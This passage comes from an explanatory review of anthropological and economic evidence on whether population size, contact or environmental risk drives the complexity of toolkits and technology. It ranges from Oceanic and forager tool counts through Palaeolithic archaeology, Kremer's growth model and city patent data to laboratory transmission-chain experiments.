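The ten societies provide fairly good evidence that larger island populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and weaker evidence that their tools had more parts. The evidence for an effect of contact is only slight. The best estimate is that high-contact societies had about 30 percent more tool types than low-contact societies of the same size, but the data are also compatible with no effect or with a doubling. If the true effect were 30 percent and other islands varied as much as these do, researchers would need about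 50 societies, half of them with high contact, for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

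## Toolkits of foragers and farmers: environmental risk against population size

The islanders Kline and Boyd studied farmed as well as fished. Most researchers who have looked for a link between population and tools among peoples who live by hunting, fishing and gathering have not found one. They have usually found a link with climate instead, which they explain by the risk hypothesis, according to which people make more tools, and more elaborate ones, where failing to get food is more likely or would do more harm.

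### Why risk should make tools more elaborate

Oswalt, whose method of counting tools most of these studies use, thought diet was the main influence on the complexity of tools. A pointed stick is enough to dig up a root, but catching a seal takes a more complicated tool because the seal moves. He expected people who depended on moving prey to have more complex tools, especially if the prey lived in water.

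The archaeologist Robin Torrence focused more on how much time people had. She argued that people who are short of time make specialised tools because these tend to work better, according to the summary by Collard, Buchanan and colleagues (2013) in *Risk, mobility or population size?*. Suppose salmon run up a river for three weeks a year. A family whose all-purpose spear misses half the fish can't make up the loss after the run ends, so a barbed fish spear or a trap is worth the trouble of making. Each specialised tool does only one job, so people need more kinds of tools, and specialised tools usually have more parts.

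Torrence later decided that shortage of time was only the immediate cause, and that the underlying one was the risk of running out of food. *Technological variability at Sibudu Cave*, a study of a Stone Age site in South Africa, separates two elements of her idea, the probability that people fail to meet their dietary needs and the severity of that failure. The severity determines how reliable their tools have to be. Elaborate tools take time to make and repair, so simple ones are the better choice where failure is unlikely or there is something else to eat.

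Researchers estimate risk from climate. Their measures include rainfall, the length of the growing season and the amount of new plant growth per square metre each year. Another is effective temperature, which Collard and colleagues calculate as

ET = (18W − 10C)/(W − C + 8)

where W and C are the average temperatures of the warmest and coldest months in degrees Celsius. The result approximates the temperature at the start and end of the growing season. It is 18 wherever the coldest month averages 18 degrees, the lower limit for tropical plants, and 10 wherever the warmest month averages 10 degrees, the boundary with polar climates. A place with a 20-degree summer and a freezing winter scores 12.9. The risk hypothesis predicts more elaborate toolkits where these measures are low.

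All of these measures are averages, which is a weakness. A short growing season that never fails may be safer than a long one with a drought every ten years, but effective temperature ranks the long one as safer.

The population and risk hypotheses could both be true, but they make opposite predictions about productive environments. The anthropologist Lawrence Keeley found that foragers live at higher densities where plants grow well. Toolkits should therefore be simpler in less productive environments if population matters most, and more complex there if risk does. Michael Shott proposed a third hypothesis, that people who move camp often have fewer tools because they have to carry them.

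Five Aboriginal peoples of Australia show how hard it can be to separate these influences. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology*, give their food-getting tools by Oswalt's method:

| People | Tools | Tool parts | Parts per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitapita | 15 | 63 | 4.2 |
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 | 2.6 |
| Groote Eylandt | 13 | 32 | 2.5 |
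| Tasmanians | 11 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Tiwi | 11 | 14 | 1.3 |

They conclude that the Tasmanians were at the low end of the range but not outliers. They also say that Henrich's claim of hundreds more tools across Bass Strait came from Rhys Jones, who had compared the Tasmanian toolkit with a rough combined tally for several mainland peoples. This is a serious correction to the Tasmanian case. But they go too far in saying that the number of parts doesn't differ much either, since the Pitapita had four times as many parts as the Tasmanians.

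Environmental risk could explain why the Arrernte and Pitapita, who lived in dry country, had more complex tools than the Tiwi in the wet tropics. It does not explain why the Tasmanians, who had the coldest climate of the five groups, had nearly the fewest tool parts. Isolation fits both the Tasmanians and the Tiwi, though Groote Eylandt is also an island.

### Eight tests

A fair test has to compare population with at least one rival explanation. In 2016, Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that did so, two of which found an effect of population.

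| Year | Sample | Did population matter? | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 20 foraging peoples worldwide | No | Effective temperature and plant growth |
| 2008 | Same data, with more measures | No | Mainly risk, also mobility |
| 2010 | Fishing in central California, about 950 to 700 years ago | No | Changed costs and benefits |
| 2010 | 10 Oceanic societies | Yes | – |
| 2013 | 85 foraging peoples in western North America | No | Rainfall in the driest month |
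| 2013 | 49 foraging peoples worldwide | Not after allowing for risk and mobility | Risk |
| 2013 | 40 farming and herding peoples | Yes | – |
| 2015 | Projectile points in Texas, 13,000 to 400 years ago | No | Global temperature |

In the 2005 study, Collard, Kemery and Banks compared risk, diet, mobility and population as predictors of the number of tools and tool parts. Read thought that their result depended on their choice of statistical method, so in 2008 he tried several others and added the length of the growing season. Risk still had the strongest influence in most of his analyses, while mobility had a smaller influence and population had none. Henrich also used the 2005 data to compare risk, mobility and diet, and found that only risk explained a significant share of the differences in complexity. The two sides therefore agree that risk affects foragers' toolkits, but disagree about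 whether population does too.

The study of 85 peoples covered more than food-getting tools. Collard and colleagues took 45 entries on technology and material culture from a catalogue of western North American peoples and recoded nearly all of them, producing 99 traits that a people either had or lacked. Each people's score was the number of traits it had. Peoples with drier dry seasons tended to have higher scores, even after the researchers allowed for shared history and contact between groups, while population and mobility made no difference.

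The scoring may have hidden some of what they were looking for. One entry in the catalogue had three levels: fishing nets probably absent, only small hand nets, or gill nets and seines. It became two traits, one for having only small hand nets and one for having gill nets and seines. A people with the larger and more elaborate nets therefore scored one point, the same as a people with only hand nets. If many of the recoded entries worked this way, the total measures how many kinds of task people had some technology for, but reflects little of how difficult that technology was.

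Collard, Buchanan and O'Brien analysed a sample of 49 peoples at three scales. Worldwide, population size was correlated with some toolkit measures, but the link disappeared when they controlled for risk and mobility. They found no link within North America or the Pacific Northwest.

Buchanan, O'Brien and Collard studied a single region, Texas, through time, which avoids comparing the work of different ethnographers. The number of projectile point types changed with global temperature but not with population. However, global temperature is only a rough guide to the risks that people faced in Texas, and a new type of point is not necessarily harder to make than an old one.

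The Californian study concerns a single change, a switch on the central coast from nets to hooks and lines, although nets caught more food for the time spent. Codding and Jones considered two explanations. A shrinking population might have lost the skill of net fishing, or changed conditions might have made it less worthwhile, since netting takes a team and line fishing does not. Population density did fall, as expected under both explanations. But Codding and Jones expected a loss of skill to lead slowly back to an older technique, whereas the switch was quick and the hooks were of a new kind. Henrich and colleagues complain that the study contains no empirical test, which is too harsh, because the speed of the change is evidence against the gradual decline in Henrich's model. The study doesn't rule out another effect of population, since a thinly spread population may struggle to put together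 a net crew.

The risk hypothesis has also failed some tests. In 2011, Collard and co-workers compared foragers on the coast of the Pacific Northwest with those on the inland plateau, where their measures suggested that life was riskier. They did not find the expected differences in tools. They proposed that risk strongly influences toolkits only when groups differ greatly in risk, which may be true. But unless researchers say beforehand how large the difference has to be, they can use this proposal to explain away any negative result, just as they can by appealing to unmeasured contact.

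### How much the count shows

The count of six negative studies to two positive ones exaggerates the evidence against an effect of population size. Henrich and colleagues point out that three of the six negative studies used the same or very similar data. The two positive studies also overlap, because both include Malekula, Tikopia and Chuuk. *Expanding the causal menu*, a 2024 paper on explaining human evolution, reports growing support for risk as a cause of complex culture, but its summary relies on the same 2016 count and adds no new test.

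Vaesen and colleagues give the number of farming peoples as 45, but the published study lists 40. They may have confused that study with *Risk of Resource Failure and Toolkit Variation in Small-Scale Farmers and Herders* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2012), which used 45 groups and found that none of its measures of risk predicted the groups' toolkits.

Among the 40 peoples, Collard and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the logarithms of population and number of tools, and of 0.63 between those of population and number of tool parts. Population alone accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent in the number of parts. Adding rainfall and effective temperature raised these figures by only two or three percentage points. Unlike Kline and Boyd, they did not control for how much ethnographers had written about each people. If ethnographers wrote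 more about larger peoples, some of the correlation could come from fuller records.

They suggest three reasons why farmers and foragers might differ. Farming may change which factors shape toolkits, for example by making people's tools less sensitive to risk. Foragers may have stronger customs of sharing information, which would protect small groups from losing skills. Or population size may affect toolkits only above about 12,000 people, the size of the largest foraging group in the 2005 sample.

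A threshold that high would fit the theory poorly, because every doubling of population helps equally in Henrich's equation, and in several later models the benefit is largest in very small groups.

A simpler possibility is that the foraging groups were too similar in size for an effect to show. Their populations ranged from about 90 to 12,000, while those of the farmers ranged from the low thousands to tens of millions, about twice as wide a spread on a logarithmic scale. If population affected foragers' tools exactly as it affected farmers', halving the spread would reduce the correlation between population and number of tools from 0.52 to about 0.29. A study of 20 peoples would detect a correlation that weak less than a quarter of the time, and a study of 85 about three-quarters of the time. The 2005 result is therefore poor evidence that population doesn't matter. The study of 85 peoples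 is much better evidence, if its scores and population figures are sound.

### Whether headcounts measure the right thing

Defenders of the theory mainly object to the population figures. Nearly all the studies comparing forager peoples took these figures from a compilation by the archaeologist Lewis Binford, who defined population as the number of people to whom an ethnographer's description applied. Henrich and colleagues say this definition often divides people who learned from one another. The 85 peoples include nine Shoshone groups and four Paiute groups. The Spring Valley and Reese River Shoshone spoke the same language and had very similar cultures, but count as separate peoples because they usually lived in different places. Shoshone groups also intermarried, raided together and held yearly rituals.

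Trade connected larger areas. The Yurok, Karok and Hupa of northern California used the same shell money, originally from British Columbia. Further south, the Chumash made huge numbers of shell beads for currency. The Sierra Miwok, who lived near the border between two currency areas, exchanged one currency for the other. Henrich and colleagues say that counting these peoples separately is like testing the theory by counting the tools in different American cities.

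This trade, like the kula exchanges in the Trobriand Islands, may not have involved any teaching. But baskets and bows also spread widely across the region, so at least some techniques crossed these boundaries.

Binford's numbers may also be wrong as headcounts. Henrich and colleagues compared them with Martin Baumhoff's for 15 Californian peoples, and only one figure matched. For the North Foothills Yokuts, Binford gives 360 people and Baumhoff 3,900. Underestimating every population by the same proportion would not affect the correlations, but the errors vary widely. The logarithms of the two sets of figures have a correlation of only 0.30, or 0.65 without the Mono Lake Paiute, for whom Baumhoff's figure is about 40 times Binford's.

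Errors like these make a real effect harder to detect. If Baumhoff's figures are right and even the milder disagreement is typical, the expected correlation would shrink from 0.29 to about 0.19, and the study of 85 peoples would probably have missed it.

In their 2016 review, Collard and colleagues reply that researchers obtained most of the forager figures in the same way as the farmers' figures, which did predict toolkits. Henrich and colleagues deny this, because the farmers' figures came mainly from the eHRAF archive and usually described whole peoples with their own languages and territories. Henrich and colleagues are right about the source but overstate the difference between the two sets of figures. Where ethnographers had described only part of a farming people, Collard and colleagues also counted only that part, which is much like Binford's definition.

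Foragers' toolkits are more complex in unproductive environments, so the critics also argue that better population figures could rescue the theory only if the true populations were larger there, which would contradict Keeley's finding. This argument counts against the view that population explains the pattern instead of risk, but not against the view that both matter. If productive environments make life safer and also support more people, the two influences have opposite effects on toolkit complexity and can mask each other. A regression can separate them only if it has a good measure of each.

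The best direct evidence of mixing comes from the Ache of Paraguay and the Hadza of Tanzania. For *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates*, Hill, Wood and colleagues (2014) interviewed people about their dealings with adults of the same sex in other bands, covering 1,201 pairs from 20 Ache bands and 42 Hadza bands. In any year, two randomly chosen adults had a 5 to 29 percent chance of interacting in various cultural or cooperative ways. If each year were independent, even at the lowest rate a pair would have a 64 percent chance of interacting at least once in 20 years. People with a ritual relationship interacted more than kin did.

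This is strong evidence that foragers don't depend on their own band for things to learn. It counts against Andersson and Read's view that groups are largely self-sufficient, though it doesn't answer their doubt that such meetings last long enough to pass on difficult skills. It gives less support to the complaint about headcounts, because the bands in each sample all belonged to one people. If the Hadza mix throughout their territory, a headcount of all the Hadza may reasonably measure how many people they can learn from. The complaint is stronger for the Shoshone, because the headcount divides them.

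### What would make the theory testable

Defenders of the theory therefore need a separate measure of contact, and a prediction that they commit themselves to in advance.

Henrich and colleagues suggest measuring contact between groups by the percentage of tools they share and how quickly that percentage falls with distance. Collard and his co-workers had compared the number of tools in neighbouring groups, which is little guide to contact. Two groups with 20 tools each might have none in common, while a group with 10 tools might share all of them with a neighbour that has 20. Jordan and Shennan studied many of the same western North American peoples and found that nearby groups did have more similar technology, even after removing the effects of ecology.

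Shared tools are not always a reliable sign of contact. *Deep history of cultural and linguistic evolution among Central African hunter-gatherers* (2024) covers the food-getting tools of ten groups, which had between 9 and 25 types each. Groups that lived closer together did not share more of these tools, whereas the distribution of musical instruments matched geography much better. The researchers interpret the tools as adaptations to local environments, so two groups could be in regular contact and still use different tools because they hunted different animals. Groups with more tools did not have more musical instruments. This is mild evidence against the idea that a large pool of learners enriches every part of a culture, though ten groups are too few to rule it out.

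Researchers can also estimate how often people meet. The archaeologist Matt Grove proposed that encounter rates depend on population density multiplied by mobility. *Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density* (2021) applies his finding that modern foragers' mobility falls with the square root of density, which would make encounters proportional to the square root of density. A people living at a hundredth of their neighbours' density would then have a tenth as many encounters. Sparse populations would be less isolated than their density suggests, but they would still meet fewer people, as the critics' argument about productivity assumes. The paper describes the evidence for this rule as relatively weak.

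Interviews like those of Hill and colleagues come closest to providing the data needed to test the theory. In a population with 400 adults of one sex, a person would deal with about 20 of them in a year if the yearly chance of contact were 5 percent, and about 116 if it were 29 percent. A headcount would not show this difference. Interviewers could also ask who had shown whom how to make something, and include people from neighbouring groups in the interviews.

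To rate how much contact past peoples had with one another, researchers would have to use records of marriages, visits and joint rituals. The raters should not know how many tools each people had.

### When environment and population act together

Even with a perfect measure of contact, population size and toolkit size might not show a simple correlation, because a headcount describes one moment while a toolkit builds up over generations. In McElreath's equation for gains and losses, a society that loses 10 percent of its tool types each generation takes about seven generations to move halfway to a new level. If disease had halved a group shortly before an ethnographer arrived, the survivors would still have had most of the larger population's tools. Foraging groups whose numbers had recently risen or fallen by different amounts could therefore show little link between size and tools, even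 if population had shaped those tools over the long run.

The environment also affects whether extra knowledge is worth having. In a simulation by Vegvari and Foley, described in Collard and colleagues' review, pressure on resources led to more complex culture even when the population was small and innovation was costly. They criticise Henrich's model for never testing its tools against the environment.

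Environmental risk and population size could both shape toolkits if risk determines how many kinds of tools are useful and the number of learners limits how many kinds a population can maintain. Suppose a population can maintain 30 kinds. In a mild climate where only 10 are useful, it will have 10, and doubling the population will change nothing. In a harsh climate where 40 would be useful, it will have 30, and more learners would allow it to have more. For this explanation to hold, population size must predict the size of foragers' toolkits better where risk is high than where it is low.

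## Population and invention from the Palaeolithic to modern cities

Because toolkits build up slowly, some researchers follow population and technology over very long periods. Others compare continents or cities, which differ in size far more than foraging peoples do. The effect of population size is hard to isolate in these studies because better technology also supports larger populations, and large societies tend to differ from small ones in wealth, institutions and specialisation too.

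### Modern behaviour in Africa and Europe

About 45,000 years ago, people in Europe and western Asia began to leave behind a much wider range of objects, including art, threaded beads, small stone blades, antler and ivory tools, and bone pipes. Archaeologists call this change the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, and many regard it as the beginning of "modern" human behaviour. But people with modern anatomy had by then lived in Africa for more than 100,000 years, and some of the same kinds of objects appear there much earlier. Barbed bone harpoon points from Katanda in Congo are about 90,000 years old, and shell ornaments and abstract art from Blombos Cave in South Africa are about 75,000 years old. Such objects then disappear from the African record and return permanently only from about 40,000 years ago.

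Some researchers, including the archaeologist Richard Klein, have attributed modern behaviour to a late biological change in human mental abilities. Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, object that people had already spread out of Africa by then, so the mutation would have had to spread round the world after them. A late mutation would also fail to explain the early signs of modern behaviour in Africa. They argue that people could keep the skills behind modern behaviour only where they lived close enough together.

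Their simulation uses the two-stage copying rule that Vaesen later varied, in which people copy their parents first and then more skilled adults. They scattered groups across a map, let people migrate between them and followed average skill for 100 generations. Once there were about 50 groups, adding more made little difference, and skill depended mainly on connectedness, meaning how densely the groups were packed and how far people moved. When one half of the map had ten times the density of the other, its people became more skilled and stayed ahead, even though migrants could cross the border. Contact helped most with the hardest skills.

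To test the idea, Powell and his co-authors took ancient population densities from a study of mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers. Geneticists can use differences in this DNA between living people to estimate a population's past effective size, meaning the size of a randomly mating population that would show the same diversity. (This differs from the effective cultural population size.) The estimate for Europe 45,000 years ago was 2,905, or about one person per 3,000 square kilometres. Powell's team treated that density as the threshold for modern behaviour and worked out when other regions reached it. Sub-Saharan Africa is 2.7 times as large as the habitable part of Europe, so it would have reached the threshold at an effective population of about 7,900.

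| Region | Reached Europe's density (years ago) | Archaeological evidence (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 101,000 | From about 90,000, then absent until about 40,000 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 40,000 | Roughly the same date |
| Southern Asia | 52,000 | 30,000 |
| Northern and central Asia | 40,000 | 22,000 |

The method works well in the first two regions but is off by about 20,000 years in the other two. Powell and colleagues suggest that Asian populations were too divided for the genetic method to work properly, or that groups in southern Asia were numerous but did not move far enough to meet. The second suggestion again uses unmeasured contact to explain a failed prediction. They also admit that their estimates show no fall in Africa's population when the early skills disappeared. They think a method based on a single stretch of DNA may have missed a temporary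 crash, and cite signs that the climate was worsening and people were abandoning parts of southern Africa.

The African date is also much less certain than it looks. The 95 percent range for Europe's effective population runs from 280 to nearly 16,000, so the number needed in sub-Saharan Africa could be anywhere from about 770 to 43,500. Europe may also be a poor place to find a threshold, because the new objects seem to have arrived with modern humans. If the migrants brought their skills with them, their density was at most an example of one high enough to keep those skills, and a lower density might also have been enough.

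Larger populations also leave more behind for archaeologists to find. If archaeologists had a 20 percent chance of finding any beads from a small population, they would have an 89 percent chance of finding some from a population ten times as large with the same habits. Powell and his co-authors expected this effect but did not include it in their model.

### Evidence from genes and shellfish

Vaesen and colleagues object that skill in the model should grow whenever population grows, so researchers should look for the start of growth instead of a critical density. When they did this with the same genetic estimates, the dates did not match in sub-Saharan Africa, Australia, southern Asia or northern Asia. The objection is only partly right, because each skill in Henrich's model has its own critical population size. But easy and hard skills should then appear one by one as a population grows.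 This pattern fits the gradual record in southern Asia and Australia better than the record in Europe, where most of the new objects appeared together.

Their more serious objection is that a 2014 study using many parts of the genome gave a different population history. In that history, Africa's population was shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, when modern behaviour appeared there, and Europe's was at its lowest when the Upper Palaeolithic began.

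Henrich and colleagues reply that these methods can't separate a population's size from how divided it is. In a divided population, two people's ancestors may have lived in separate groups for a long time, so their family lines go back further before reaching a common ancestor. This increases genetic diversity and makes the population look large. If the groups begin to mix, the population appears to shrink. An apparent decline in Africa could therefore reflect growing contact between groups, which should improve technology according to the theory.

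This is a good reason to distrust the newer estimates, but it applies equally to the older ones. Powell and his co-authors inferred that populations in Africa grew, but those populations could instead have become more separated, which should have made technology worse. Henrich and colleagues answer that Powell relied only on regions where populations had mixed. However, the evidence of mixing comes from the genes of people alive today and reveals little about Africa 100,000 years ago. *Autosomal Resequence Data Reveal Late Stone Age Signals of Population Expansion* reports data from chromosomes inherited from both parents, which fit growth in sub-Saharan Africa that began less than 50,000 years ago. Such growth could help explain why modern behaviour returned to Africa, but it came too late to explain the harpoons and beads.

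Shell sizes provide evidence of past population size that doesn't depend on genes. People usually take the biggest shellfish first, so the remaining ones tend to be smaller where many people collect them. Klein and Steele (2013), in *Archaeological shellfish size and later human evolution in Africa*, applied this to the African Middle Stone Age, about 200,000 to 50,000 years ago. According to Vaesen and colleagues, Klein and his co-workers found no link between population and the occasional early signs of complex behaviour in South Africa. They also did not find that long-term population growth could explain the Later Stone Age that followed. *Shellfishing and human evolution* likewise concludes from the large shells in the oldest heaps that population growth explains neither the early symbolic objects nor the later burst of innovation.

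Shell size is an imperfect measure of population, though. The same paper estimates that a few collecting trips a year could have produced the oldest heaps, and that the collectors depended more on other foods. Large shells may therefore reflect infrequent gathering rather than a small population. *Group-specific archaeological signatures of stone tool use in wild macaques*, which compares Stone Age collectors with monkeys that crack shellfish in Thailand, notes that the environment may also have affected shell size. The shells are evidence against a simple rise in population as the cause of modern behaviour, but they don't show whether groups met more often, and contact between groups mattered most in Powell's simulations.

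A record from the Kenyan coast suggests that "Africa" is too large a unit for these comparisons. At the cave of Panga ya Saidi, people switched abruptly to small quartz and chert tools about 68,000 years ago, according to *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal*. Small tools continue through the 15 later occupation layers, including those from the period when the early ornaments and bone tools had disappeared further south. Smaller tools aren't necessarily harder to make, so this is evidence of continuity, not growing complexity. Counting the steps needed to make the tools in each layer would test the theory better.

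Climate could also affect technology through population. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, suggest that western Eurasia could support a moderately large population because cold north-eastern Eurasia was a reserve for the animals people hunted. If so, a change in climate or prey might have changed population size, which then affected technology. Population density remains a possible explanation for modern behaviour, but the dates so far don't confirm it.

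### Population and technology feeding each other

The economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) covers a much longer period and combines two assumptions. The first is that more people have more ideas, which everyone can use, since one farmer's use of a new plough design doesn't stop others from using it. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until food becomes scarce again. Better technology then leads to more people instead of richer people, and the extra people produce still more technology.

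A simple version of the model needs only two equations. Let P be population and A the level of technology, and suppose that each person adds the same amount, g, to its growth rate:

growth rate of A = gP

Land is limited, so output per person falls as people crowd onto it. If output per person is A/P^s, where s measures the effect of crowding, and population always adjusts until people have just enough to live on, then A must grow s times as fast as P. Therefore

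growth rate of P = (g/s)P

Kremer's main prediction is that for most of history a population's growth rate is proportional to its size. If s is one third, for example, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 percent more people.

In Kremer's model, each doubling of the population takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 10,000 years, the second takes 5,000 and the third 2,500, so the population would become infinite within 20,000 years. Actual growth stopped accelerating this way when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Population also matters far more in Kremer's model than in Henrich's. Doubling the population doubles the growth rate of technology in Kremer's model, but only adds a fixed amount to the change in skill in Henrich's. This is because Kremer's inventors add their ideas together, while Henrich's learners copy only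 the best result at one skill.

Kremer found that world population grew faster as it became larger, but his figures for early periods are weak. He took his estimates for 1 million, 300,000 and 25,000 BC from Edward Deevey. Hanson (2000), who studied the long-run growth of the world economy, warns that Deevey cited no sources for these estimates and never published them in a peer-reviewed journal. Prehistorians often produce such estimates by multiplying the area people had settled by the population density of modern foragers. Estimates made this way would rise as people spread to new continents, even if their technology stayed the same.

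Even perfect figures would not show whether population growth advances technology or technology increases population. The economists Ashraf and Galor found that between the years 1 and 1500, better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but had no significant effect on living standards. This is good evidence for the Malthusian half of Kremer's model. It also means that population and technology could be linked entirely because better technology supports more people, even if the extra people contributed no ideas.

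Kremer's comparison of isolated landmasses deals with this problem better. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another. If people began with similar technology everywhere, the larger landmasses had more people mainly because they had more land. Kremer reports that the societies with larger initial populations then had faster technological progress and population growth. Since differences in technology did not create the initial differences in population, this is better evidence than world population growth that population size affects technological progress.

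Kremer's comparison covers only four landmasses, which would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in 24. A larger continent also has more kinds of plants and animals that people might domesticate, and farming increases both population and the range of useful tools. Tasmania adds little evidence, because the causes of its simple technology are disputed. The comparison therefore supports a broad effect of size, including everything that comes with a larger area, but can't isolate the effect of the number of people.

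### Words gained and lost

Languages may allow a cleaner test than tools, because people learn them entirely from one another and the local environment influences them less. Speakers of different languages also learn less from each other, so it is easier to tell who belongs to which population. Henrich and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Polynesian languages by Bromham, Hua and others, which found that larger populations gained basic words faster and smaller ones lost them faster.

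This is useful because the counts of fishing tools in Oceania couldn't show whether large populations had more tools because they invented them faster or lost them more slowly. For words, population seems to affect both. If every speaker were equally likely to coin a word and people copied one another at random, a population ten times as large would coin ten times as many words, but each would have only a tenth of the chance of spreading to everyone. The two effects would cancel out, and large populations would not gain words faster. The fact that they do suggests that something else helps new words to spread.

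The implications for technology are less clear. Basic vocabulary covers common things, and a new word for something like "hand" usually replaces an old one without adding to what speakers know or can do. A population could therefore gain words quickly without its language becoming richer. Related languages also inherit features from a common ancestor, and people on neighbouring islands borrow words from each other, so each language provides less independent evidence than a separate experiment would.

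Henrich and colleagues add that three studies found that languages with more speakers tend to have more speech sounds, though the effect was small. They also report preliminary evidence from Europe that widely spoken languages convey information more efficiently. These results make a general effect of population on culture more believable, but a language can have more sounds without being harder to learn or more useful.

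### Patents in large cities

Some of the strongest evidence that invention rises faster than population comes from modern cities. Henrich and colleagues cite research by Bettencourt, Lobo and others, published in 2007, in which the size of a city was a powerful predictor of its new patents, inventors and "supercreative" jobs. Researchers describe such patterns with a scaling equation,

Y = cN^b

where Y is the number of patents, N is the city's population, c is a constant and b is the exponent. If b is 1, a city with ten times as many people produces ten times as many patents. Patents rise more than proportionally if b is above 1. With an exponent of 1.25, for example, ten times as many people would produce about 18 times as many patents, or 1.8 times as many per person.

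This relationship is much steeper than the one for fishing tools in Oceania, where the exponent was 0.27. But the two exponents measure different things, because an island's toolkit includes only what its people still know how to make, while a patent counts even if everybody soon forgets the invention. Cities also share nearly all their technology with the rest of the world, so nobody tries to measure a city's technology by counting tools. Henrich and colleagues argue that the know-how behind invention spreads less easily than its products, because people can't write all of it down and send it elsewhere.

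However, the movement of skilled people to cities could produce much of the pattern. Suppose a country has one city of a million people and ten towns of 100,000 each, all with ten inventors per 100,000 people. If half the inventors in each town move to the city, the city will have 15 per 100,000 and the towns five. The city will then appear three times as inventive per person as the towns, although the country has no more inventors than before.

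Researchers would learn more by following inventors before and after they move. If inventors produce more in a large city than they did in a small one, and this holds across many industries, contact with others is a likely reason. But patents count only inventions that someone chose to protect by law, so a city with many firms that have patent lawyers will file more patents than one where firms keep their methods secret. Drawing a city's boundary to exclude suburbs where many inventors live could also change both the population and the exponent. City data support the strong form of the claim about invention, but mainly as a description of where invention happens. They are weaker evidence that a country's total invention would rise more than proportionally if its population grew.

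### Why each advance takes more researchers

The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that new advances take more and more researchers over time. This is compatible with the city data, which compare places at the same time. A large city could be more inventive per person than a small one in every year, even as researchers in both found each further improvement harder to make.

It does challenge the assumption in Kremer's model that each person always adds the same amount to the growth rate. Suppose instead that each person's contribution shrinks as technology advances, so that

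growth rate of A = gP/A^b

where b measures how quickly advances become harder. If b is 1, a society with twice the technology needs twice as many people to keep it growing at the same rate, and if b is 2, it needs four times as many. As long as the Malthusian link holds, the growth rates of technology and population are then proportional to P^(1 − sb). With s at one third and b at 1.5, quadrupling the population would double the growth rate instead of quadrupling it. Larger populations would still advance faster, provided b stayed below 3.

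Once better technology no longer leads to larger families, population growth stops offsetting the increasing difficulty of invention. Progress then slows unless a larger share of people become researchers or each researcher becomes more productive. This resembles Mesoudi's result that skills level off when more advanced techniques take longer to learn.

Whether research productivity is falling can also depend partly on how it is measured. A team that raises a machine's output from 100 units to 110 achieves a 10 percent gain. If a team of the same size later raises it from 1,000 to 1,010, it adds just as many units but achieves only a 1 percent gain. Whether research has become harder depends on whether units or percentages matter more. By either measure, doubling the number of researchers may not double the rate of progress, because the effect depends on how much others have already found.

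### Numbers, wealth and specialists

Wealth is a serious rival explanation for the city data, since large cities tend to be richer and can pay for laboratories and universities. It is a weaker explanation for Kremer's landmasses. If Malthus was right about the ancient world, as Ashraf and Galor's results suggest he largely was, people on the larger landmasses were not much better off on average. Average wealth therefore can't easily explain why technology advanced faster there, although rulers of large states could still gather enough wealth to support craftsmen and scholars.

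The economist Ester Boserup proposed that population might also drive invention because crowding forces people to find new ways of getting food. Vaesen and colleagues reply that hungry people have other options, such as moving away. Henrich and colleagues think that need alone isn't enough, because people who have never met anyone with a solution often fail to find one. Crowding depends on the number of people relative to the food supply, so Boserup's theory predicts that a small, crowded island should innovate as much as an equally crowded continent. The collective brain theory predicts that the continent should be ahead, and Kremer's comparison favours that prediction.

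Institutions are harder to separate from population. Writing, markets, schools and patent laws help people share ideas or reward them for doing so, and some may be practical only in large societies. Controlling for institutions therefore has the same drawback as controlling for specialisation in Oceania, but ignoring them would mean attributing the effects of good institutions to population size. Comparing regions with similar populations but different institutions would show how much institutions contribute on their own.

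The survival of a specialist craft can depend more on how many people practise it than on total population. In the Levant in the fifth and third millennia BC, a few specialist potters shaped pots from coils on a wheel, which was more efficient than working by hand, but they worked only for the elite. Henrich and colleagues, citing research by Valentine Roux, report that each time the elite lost power, the potters' networks collapsed and the technique disappeared. Wheel coiling became permanent only later, when enough potters knew it for the craft to survive such upheavals. The number of potters depended on who was allowed to learn the craft and who would pay for the pots.

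## Laboratory experiments on group size

Unlike historians, experimenters can separate the effect of group size from the effects of wealth or institutions, because they decide how many people each learner can learn from. They give participants a task, score the results, and then bring in newcomers who study what the previous participants made before trying the task themselves. Each set of participants is a generation, and a series of generations is called a transmission chain.

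*Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* (Caldwell and Millen, 2010) describes an early experiment from 1961. Jacobs and Campbell placed accomplices in small groups to exaggerate how much movement they saw in an optical illusion, then gradually replaced them with ordinary participants. Estimates stayed exaggerated for several generations after the last accomplice left, then returned to normal.

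Most of these experiments compare one demonstrator with three, four or five. Such small numbers can still test Henrich's model. In the model, every doubling has the same effect, so increasing the number of demonstrators from one to four should help as much as increasing the number of learners from 1,000 to 4,000.

### Paper planes with one, two or three demonstrators

Caldwell and Millen asked 300 people to make paper planes that would fly as far as possible. They divided the participants into 30 chains of ten. Each participant had five minutes to watch others and five minutes to fold a plane from a single sheet, then earned ten pence for each metre flown in the best of three throws. Newcomers could watch one, two or three people, depending on the chain.

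Caldwell and Millen expected more demonstrators to bring faster improvement. Flights became longer over the generations in chains with one or two demonstrators, but not reliably in chains with three. The differences between the three conditions could be due to chance, so the experiment shows no benefit from extra demonstrators but doesn't establish that they were harmful.

One possible reason is lack of time. Caldwell and Millen had to replace people faster in the larger groups to keep everyone's building time the same. With three demonstrators, every 100 seconds somebody left the group and a newly finished plane replaced the oldest one on display. A learner who concentrated on one design could lose sight of it soon after starting to build.

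Michael Muthukrishna and his co-workers suggested another reason, that paper planes are simple enough for anyone to copy. An earlier experiment by Caldwell and Millen supports this, because planes improved even when participants saw only finished ones and never watched anybody fold. In a chain with a single demonstrator, participants also can't choose the best person to copy. If their planes still improve, the average copy must be better than the original, but Henrich's model is about skills for which the average copy is worse.

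### Keeping or losing a fishing net

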